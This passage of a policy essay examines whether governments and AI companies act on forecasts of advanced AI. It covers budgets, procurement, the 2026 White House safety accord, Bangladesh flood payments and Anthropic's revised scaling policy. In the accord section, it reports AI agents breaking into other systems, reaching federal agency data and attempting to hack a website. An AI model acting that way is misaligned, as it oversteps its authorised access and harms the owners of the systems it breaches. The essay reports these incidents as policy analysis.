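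A company that cannot slow down alone may still be able to do more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The company can expand safety research by giving customers less computing power, without changing when new capabilities arrive. In the model's main case, doing this early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. Under the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

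These results depend on how much danger a unit of safety research removes, which nobody knows. In the model, a regulator also limits how much service customers lose, whereas a company acting alone could lose those customers to a rival. Anthropic could probably afford some of that loss, since Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand. Its outside shareholders could not easily stop it from accepting the loss. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance profit against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

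## Government budgets, procurement and preparation for advanced AI

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected this in 2026. Few leaders have accepted a short timeline so plainly. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* as one of several senior European officials who accept short timelines.

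Governments have less reason than AI companies to fear losing customers to a rival if they slow down. But they usually need a legislature's approval to spend more, and they must follow detailed purchasing rules.

### Forecasts in official documents

Von der Leyen did not name a source for either date. Her first date, 2050, is roughly what a reader of expert surveys might have expected at the time. Her newer date is much sooner than any large survey's forecast and close to what the heads of AI companies were predicting, so the Commission may have taken it from them. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan similarly anticipates that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities".

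American legislators have also heard individual estimates. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the arrival date of AGI "the 64 billion dollar question", according to TIME, and the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders thought AGI might be as little as three years away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to using a survey because it cites forecasts from specialists and superforecasters, but it advises governments and does not control their budgets.

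No government seems to have attributed a budget line, a contract or a new post to a survey of AI timelines. Surveys may still have influenced these decisions without being cited, because officials usually justify spending by describing a need, not a probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. An agency could plan for advanced AI in the same way and never mention a survey.

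The creation of Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is the best candidate for a government decision prompted by a warning about AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in October 2023 in a speech that quoted a statement by AI experts on the risk of extinction. But the experts had given no date or probability, and the decision may have had other causes. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier had made AI a prominent political issue, and Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety and wanted to lead on the subject.

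### What governments spend on AI institutes

Three public bodies do much of the testing or supervision of the most capable models in Britain, the United States and the EU. The British institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly test models and develop standards. The EU AI Office also enforces the law on general-purpose models. The table compares each body with a larger organisation.

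| Body | Money or staff | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Anthropic: nearly $10 billion on computing in July to September 2026 |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2024, for its predecessor) | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: about $940 million a year |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | European Medicines Agency: about 900 staff |

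The British increase, worth about $161 million, would pay for a day and a half of Anthropic's computing. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because testing a model costs far less than building one and running it for millions of customers. The nuclear regulator also has duties that CAISI does not, inspecting reactors and issuing licences. Still, CAISI's $10 million is small for a body that has to keep up with several companies. If a skilled researcher costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, that budget pays for 25 of them and leaves nothing for computing.

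The new British money was part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out four days before the budget. The package included:

- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, of which £100 million was for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure;
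- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences;
- £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare.

The first four items come to £415 million. HM Treasury did not say how many years this money would cover, so the institute's annual budget could rise by £120 million or by much less. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice what the government is paying. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they make a public laboratory dependent on two companies whose models another public body tests.

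Incidents explain this package better than forecasts do. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it with that year's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury justified the four large items by citing the threat of cyberattacks and disease, and gave no date for AGI. The jobs programme concerns effects that have mostly not happened yet, but it is by far the cheapest item and pays for a study.

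About a month after the budget, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a much stronger warning, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wanted the G-20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. The AI Security Institute (2026), which had written to him the day before, believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

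The institute's warning, which comes from the government's own experts, is about what safety methods can do, not when AGI will arrive. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The £120 million came before the letter and the speech, so neither can have caused it. The next British budget will be a better test of whether the government acts on them.

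More money would not give the UK's AI Security Institute legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but it relies on companies' cooperation and may lose access if it becomes their regulator.

### Why new money arrives late

Von der Leyen's comparison of 2050 with "next year" shows how a budget can remain in force after the forecast behind it has changed. The EU's current seven-year budget, agreed in 2020, runs to the end of 2027. The Commission can move some money between programmes and propose revisions, but the main sums still reflect what governments thought in 2020. The next budget will run from 2028 to 2034. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, so the EU will set its spending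 for 2030 to 2034 before that period begins.

A US federal budget covers one year but takes much longer to prepare. Suppose an agency decides in January 2027 that it needs a team to test AI agents. By then the White House has nearly finished its budget request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027, so the agency puts the team into the next request, which reaches Congress in early 2028. If Congress finishes on time, the agency gets the money in October 2028. Buying computing power and software takes, say, another nine months. The team starts work properly in July 2029, two and a half years after the decision.

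Congress often does not pass its annual spending bills on time. It then usually extends the previous year's spending through a temporary law that generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes. This harms agencies whose needs change quickly more than those that do the same work every year.

A delay of two and a half years may not matter much for a threat expected in 2050, but it matters a great deal if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They suggest monitoring several indicators continuously, as financial traders do. This would help an agency learn sooner what it needs, but it would not shorten the delay in the example, where the agency already knows what it needs and spends the whole time getting it.

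Governments can move faster in an emergency. Congress can pass extra funding within weeks, as it did for Covid-19, and agencies can reassign staff. The British government announced its AI package about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But politicians must be convinced that a matter is urgent before they use these faster routes, and a visible incident convinces them much more effectively than a probability. Slow budgeting may therefore partly explain why governments appear to respond to events instead of forecasts, since an event has often happened by the time ordinary funding arrives.

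### Purchasing rules

A government that expected AI to improve rapidly would avoid long fixed-price contracts, test the product again whenever the supplier changed the underlying model, and make sure it could end the contract. Suppose a given level of AI service costs 100 this year and the market price halves every year. A three-year contract fixed at this year's price would cost 300, while one that followed the market price would cost 175. By the end, the agency with the fixed-price contract may also be using a three-year-old model.

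In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that partly meet these needs. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, keep monitoring it, and stop using it if it does not meet minimum standards. High-impact AI includes systems that help decide who receives a public benefit. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere.

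Neither memorandum sets a maximum length for AI contracts. The general federal purchasing rules at the time limited most service contracts to five years, including optional extensions, but exempted information technology. Agencies often buy a service for one year with an option to renew, and the government can usually end a contract whenever it wants. Replacing the product is harder than legally ending the contract, because the agency may have to hold a new competition, check the new supplier's security and move its data.

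These rules suit products that change quickly, including most modern software, and none of them depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become. An agency that bought a question-answering system in 2025 would have to monitor its performance, but would not have to reconsider the contract if newer systems could do all the work of the office that used it.

A further memorandum, in December 2025, required agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises the administration for reforming procurement "to block ideologically biased AI products". The institute, an advocacy group, also wants the government to study where AI is heading, but mainly to remove obstacles to progress. The administration could evidently rewrite its purchasing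 rules within months when it considered something important, but it did so here for a political aim unrelated to AI timelines.

British and European procurement rules are no more closely tied to a forecast. Britain's main catalogue for buying cloud services has limited contracts to three years with an optional fourth, but that limit was meant for cloud services in general. The British procurement note on AI deals mostly with whether suppliers disclose their use of AI. The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the contract and keep records. The clauses are optional for public bodies and leave matters such as payment and delivery to the main contract.

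Rules on changing a contract may cause more trouble than rules on its length. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, a public body may need to start a new procurement if a change materially alters what the contract covers or extends its term by more than 10%. The rule prevents officials from awarding a small contract and then expanding it for a favoured supplier. But if, midway through a contract, a supplier's chatbot becomes able to process whole applications, a council could have to run a new procurement to use that ability. A government could reduce the problem by inviting bids for the result it wants instead of a specific product.

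Low prices have allowed some agencies to move quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to offer their chatbots to agencies for $1 for a year, a price that requires no new budget. The rules against dependence will be tested when the offer ends, because staff may by then have built their work around the product.

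### Forethought's account of slow adoption in Washington

Governments can also prepare for AI by buying it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the American government will not be able to supervise AI companies or respond to AI-driven threats if it falls far behind in using AI. For instance, a regulator that reviews reports manually may not notice what thousands of AI agents are doing.

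Vaintrob reported that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and that the gap was widening. The Department of Defense held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so a government-wide average would understate how far behind civilian agencies were. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, but this count is a weak measure because a single use may be a small experiment or may affect millions of people.

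Most of the causes she lists predate modern AI. Agencies lack technical staff, money and up-to-date computer systems, and their purchasing procedures are complicated. Officials, like water managers, have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. AI adds a difficulty because it works best with well-organised data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper.

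Vaintrob also expects the gap to grow even if the government stays the same number of years behind. Suppose the private sector's AI capability doubles every year and the government is always one year behind. If the private sector is at 2 this year and the government is at 1, the gap is 1. Three years later they are at 16 and 8, and the gap is 8, though the private sector is still twice as capable. The growing gap is a problem if, for example, the number of AI actions that agencies must check grows with private capability, but it matters less in a contest where relative strength decides the result.

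She recommends measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and approving a product once for use by several agencies. She argues that staff who adopt AI slowly can learn which tools are safe, while an agency that waits for a crisis may buy whatever is available and skip the testing. The government would also have less bargaining power if a few companies controlled the best models by then. She also wants people outside government to prepare for two failures. The government could become too weak to respond, and private or foreign organisations would have to take over some of its functions. It could also adopt AI in a rush, so teams of experts should be ready to join it at short notice.

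These arguments do not depend on a precise AI timeline. Better data and faster hiring would be useful without further AI progress, so agencies can justify them even if they think AGI is unlikely. The weakness of this case is that governments have known about these problems for years without fixing them, and a forecast adds urgency but no new money or authority.

In April 2025 Vaintrob mentioned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the initiative that Elon Musk led for its first four months, as a sign that AI adoption might be speeding up. A year after the initiative began, Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concluded that DOGE had done little about scattered data, conflicting rules or the difficulty of keeping skilled staff, and may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. This resembles the rushed adoption Vaintrob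 warned about, although the rush came from a new administration's priorities rather than an AI crisis.

### The argument that Europe is unprepared

Negele and colleagues make the fullest case that a large public institution has accepted short timelines for AGI without preparing for them. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published their paper in December 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They reviewed about 300 English-language documents, and considered both forecasts and whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms were likely to stop progress. They concluded that AGI was plausible enough in the near term for European governments to plan for it.

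They then judged Europe's preparedness on three points:

| What Europe would need | What the paper found |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the most advanced AI | European institutions have limited knowledge of progress at the frontier |
| A strong position in the AI industry | European companies are 6 to 12 months behind, and Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure |
| Coherent and well-funded policies | Plans are increasingly ambitious, but too small and too poorly connected for AGI |

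They warn that if Europe stays on its present course, it may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and falling behind economically and strategically. They also mention the war in Ukraine, weak growth and strained relations with the United States, which compete with AI for money and attention. Urgent work may be crowding out Europe's preparation for AI, as it crowded out preparation for pandemics.

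The second row measures something different from the other two. A country can prepare its benefit system, schools and cyber defences even if it hosts very little computing power. Having many data centres does not mean it has a plan for what happens when companies use them to replace office workers. Europe also has ordinary economic reasons to want some of what it lacks, such as cheaper electricity and more investment in start-ups. An official who doubts that AGI is near could therefore accept much of the paper's advice, which would make it hard to tell whether the forecast had made any difference.

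Their main recommendation is for von der Leyen to commission an AGI preparedness report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would examine how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its independence, prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. The existing plans are poorly connected, and a single report could bring them together and assign responsibility for each part. Another report may seem a weak response to a finding of unpreparedness, especially since British officials wrote many documents about pandemics instead of building capacity. But a report costs very little, so it would be worthwhile even if it had a small chance of improving a large budget.

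Draghi's report is a mixed precedent for a report on AGI. It received far more attention than most official studies, and European leaders endorsed it repeatedly. A year later, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, counted 43 of the report's 383 recommendations as fully carried out, or about 11%. Some of the others will have needed more than a year. If governments carried out an AGI report's recommendations at the same speed, the measures would arrive well into the period they were meant to prepare for.

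### Salvaggio's objection

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, thinks governments already give AGI too much attention. He argues in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) that politicians have adopted the technology companies' promises, which help those companies attract investment. He writes that "the public pays for it" when politicians believe the hype.

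His main evidence is a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He also cites the 77% who would prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

Neither question asked when AGI would arrive. A researcher could think that current methods will fail and still expect someone to find better ones within ten years. The second question asked what researchers should work on, so someone who thinks AGI is close and dangerous could agree with the 77%. Other surveys do support the title of his article, because respondents expected it to take decades for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. But AI has since progressed faster than most researchers expected, so their doubts are weaker evidence now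 than they were in March 2025.

Salvaggio's other arguments do not depend on the date. Six come from a paper he wrote with colleagues, and at least three apply directly to public spending.

People use "AGI" to mean different things. In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, move between several definitions, from a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer to one that replaces people in some demanding jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed a test in which AI turns $100,000 into $1 million. A ministry that promises to act when AGI arrives therefore commits itself to very little unless it chooses a definition.

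The hope of AGI can become an excuse to postpone difficult decisions. Salvaggio gives the example of using more energy now in the expectation that AGI will solve climate change. A health ministry that trains fewer doctors because it expects AI to do their work would be taking a similar risk.

Third, a general goal such as AGI tends to exclude people with specific knowledge. Trade unions have had little say in AGI's development, although most developers expect it to transform work. Salvaggio wants governments to name particular problems and pay for tools that solve them.

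Salvaggio disagrees with Negele and colleagues about how seriously to take AGI, but they may both be right about what governments have done. The EU has announced large investments in AI computing, including €20 billion for very large data centres known as gigafactories, but has no plan for AGI's effects on jobs or security. Salvaggio can point to the data centres as evidence that officials act on the hype, and Negele and colleagues can point to the missing plan. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon seem to influence budgets more when they support building AI than when they support preparing for the consequences, as they do at AI companies. However, governments may have wanted the data centres anyway, to keep up with American and Chinese industry.

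In a later article, *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service for someone else's religion, but he still wants sceptics to take part. Their presence would help officials choose measures that are useful whether or not AGI is close. For instance, testing the AI that a benefits agency uses today protects claimants in either case.

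### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

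The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with the companies over regulating them.

For two months the commitments had no dates. After a meeting in early December, the White House published the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

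| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Outsiders can check most of the accord's commitments, which is an improvement on OpenAI's vague promise of 20% of its computing power. But the commitments are easier to meet than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff who monitored their models, so the first commitment may change little at either company. Each company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it a narrow task, because the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Britain's readiness board for pandemic flu also existed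 on paper and had a work plan. It would be better to judge the accord by what the auditors examine, what problems they find and whether the companies fix them.

A series of incidents almost certainly prompted the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The accord's wording supports this, because it includes a request that companies make sure their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic alone had reported four such cases. Days before the accord, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the website of a third.

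On the day the accord was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from the company's own staff months before its models began breaking into other systems. The warnings were more specific than an AI timeline, but the executives and the government both took stronger action only after the damage. The accord also mentions biological and chemical threats, which have not yet led to comparable public disasters involving AI models, so it does more than respond to the latest incidents.

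The signers disagree about what the accord achieved. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. If politicians adopt Sacks's view, the accord could reduce pressure for further action, as Brunsson's theory of organisational hypocrisy would predict.

### Talks with China and a delay in Brussels

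The United States and China took a smaller step in the same month. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. A few days after the agreement, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. When the two leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

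The incident channel suggests that the negotiators had recent incidents in mind, but the two governments also had trade and military disputes to settle, and AI may have been a convenient subject on which to show progress. Neither government has announced a budget or staff for the dialogue. The channel could still be valuable because it costs almost nothing and could prevent one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack.

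*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in July postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for AI used in areas such as recruitment and credit were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply 16 months later, in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products were delayed by a year, to August 2028.

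The delay happened because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and because many governments and companies thought the rules were making Europe less competitive. It was not a response to a forecast or an incident. Postponing a duty that nobody yet knows how to meet is reasonable, and some of the extra time may produce better standards. But standards that experts began writing for the AI systems of 2023 will first apply to those of late 2027. If the Commission had planned around von der Leyen's forecast, it would also have had to ask how far AI would advance during those 16 months.

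The delay is limited evidence of a gap between warning and response, because the high-risk duties were not the EU's main protection against AGI. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the July amendment did not postpone them. These rules require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. The EU AI Office enforces them, so its staff and budget matter more for advanced AI than the new dates for the high-risk duties.

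## Arrangements that tie action to a forecast in advance

An institution can decide what it will do before a warning arrives. One way is to agree on a trigger, a rule that a specified forecast or measurement will lead to a specified action. If the rule also names who must act and reserves the money, officials do not have to argue for action each time, and the money is less likely to be diverted to other emergencies. Monnier and colleagues recommend "clear thresholds for action" in conflict prevention, where unclear triggers are one reason that help comes late. A trigger also makes waiting easier to defend, because officials have already said what evidence would lead them to act.

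### Paying for a flood before it arrives

Aid agencies usually send money after a flood has done much of its damage. Under forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, they agree beforehand on a forecast that will trigger action, a plan and a source of funds. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that nobody then has to raise money as the flood develops.

The United Nations first tried such an arrangement on a large scale in July 2020, along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. Its Central Emergency Response Fund supplied the money and the World Food Programme (WFP) made the payments. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of events and evaluates the results.

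| Date in July 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Forecasts ten days ahead gave more than a 50% chance of a flow seen about once in five years. WFP began phoning households to check their details. |
| 11 | The five-day forecast passed 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This committed WFP to paying. |
| 14 | WFP paid more than half of the households. |
| 17 | Forecast peak at the central gauge |
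| 22 | Most common date of the peak in the villages |

WFP paid 23,434 households 4,500 taka each by mobile phone ($53, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers*), enough for about two weeks' food. It paid them on average a week before the water peaked in their area, but it made the last payments on 30 July, too late for many. In the severe flood of 2019, money from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

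The forecast's influence is clearer in this operation than in the pandemic, climate and AI cases. The rule specified which forecast would trigger payments, the payments began three days after the forecast met the rule, and a similar flood a year earlier had brought no such early payment. But Bangladesh was a favourable place to start. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the country already had experience with forecast-based action and an established trigger. The UN was improving an existing routine, and American cities also found that much easier than starting a new one.

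WFP could not randomise payments in an emergency, so Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that it paid with 2,235 that were on the same lists but had no working account with bKash, a mobile payment company. To save time, WFP had hired only bKash, one of 16 such companies in the country, and could not pay people without a working account. Interviewers phoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks later.

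| Outcome | Not paid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the interview | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

(The figures for paid households add the estimated effect to the average for the others.)

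Most of these effects are modest. The largest, on hunger during the flood, comes from a smaller survey that asked people to remember events five months earlier. By the time of that survey, paid and unpaid households no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, but adults in the paid households were eating better.

The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The paid respondents were slightly better educated, and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. Seeing neighbours receive money may also have made the unpaid households less satisfied. Pople and colleagues compared early money with no money, so they could not establish whether cash five days before a flood does more good than the same cash five days after it. They also could not separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the warning that a sudden payment may have conveyed.

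### False alarms

Flood forecasts for the Jamuna are very accurate, but any trigger will sometimes release money for a flood that never comes. The fund's donors and whoever would have received the money in another emergency then bear most of the cost. The households lose little, unless they take the payment as a warning and move their animals unnecessarily. Pople and colleagues point out that the cash would still help poor families in a year without a flood.

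Cash suits uncertain forecasts because it still does some good if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a payment does 120 units of good if it arrives before a flood, 90 if it arrives afterwards and 50 if there is no flood. If the fund waits and no flood comes, it can spend the same money on another emergency and do 80 units of good. Paying on the forecast therefore gains 30 units if the flood comes and loses 30 if it does not, so the fund should pay if the chance of a flood is above 50%. If the fund instead bought something just as useful in a flood but useless otherwise, a false alarm would lose 80 units, and the threshold would rise to about 73%.

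The two stages also limit the resources wasted on false alarms. Ten days ahead, when the forecast was less certain, the trigger set off only phone calls and other preparations.

Acting quickly also meant that WFP paid only 62% of the 38,000 households it reached by phone. The whole UN pilot, which included other kinds of aid, directly reached 321,715 people instead of the planned 390,000, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

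### AI companies' conditional promises

AI companies' safety frameworks use a similar idea. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted comparable frameworks. Under these frameworks, a company tests its models for particular abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. If a model has the ability, the company must put stated safeguards in place. Anthropic's 2023 policy added that a lack of safeguards "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

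The trigger is a measurement of what a model can do now, so the company does not need to know when AGI will arrive. Managers who expect it in 2030 can agree to the same rule as managers who expect it in 2060.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, which include programs that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. But the company could change the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including one from May 2025 that changed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats covered by that level did not require protection against such people.

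In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first of its models to reach that threshold, which the company had set itself. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that in testing the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working attacks. OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols, and then released it in September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The threshold therefore seems to have delayed the model, but OpenAI itself judged when it was safe enough to release.

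### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained that its thresholds were much harder to interpret than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available before such trials finish.

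A threshold for automating AI research caused similar trouble. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Anthropic also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because if others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company had hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

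Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. The construction manager in California who preferred vague storm forecasts had a similar incentive.

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards whatever rivals do, but turns many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It grades its own progress on these goals, and in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) it judges that it met one of them, an automated way of finding holes in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early.

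Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if all rivals with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The earlier example of two competing companies shows why Anthropic would prefer a conditional promise. A company that slows down unconditionally gets −1 if its rival races, while one that slows down only when its rival does gets 1 against a rival that races and 5 against a rival that makes the same promise. But the conditional promise changes nothing unless the rival joins in and each company can check what the other is doing.

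### The critics' case, and a pause without a promise

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act, and that a company that reports high risk but carries on will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks. In their view, Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

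However, the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they conclude that an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep.

That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old one could not do the main job of a pre-agreed trigger, which is to bind an institution when acting would require a large sacrifice. Anthropic revised its trigger as its models approached the levels at which keeping the promise might have required one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

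Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would nonetheless delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

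This is evidence that one company can slow down despite competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors may have expected a short delay to cost the company little. But Anthropic chose when to start the pause and can choose when to end it, and six weeks may be too short for a rival to gain much.

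Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He wants a law to block training or deployment beyond certain levels of ability unless safety also improves. Such a law would bind his rivals too, and Anthropic could not revise it alone. Legislators could still weaken or postpone it, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI.

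### How a river differs from an AI company

Anthropic's framework and the flood payments both tie action to a threshold, but different people control the threshold and bear the cost.

| | Flood payments in Bangladesh | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger? | Aid agencies, jointly | The company |
| Who measures? | Public flood forecasters | Mostly the company's own staff |
| Who pays? | Donors, who provide the money in advance | The company, in lost time and sales |
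| Who can revise it? | The agencies, jointly | The company's board, after consulting a trust that it set up |
| What can rivals do? | An agency loses no customers by paying early | Other companies can overtake one that pauses |

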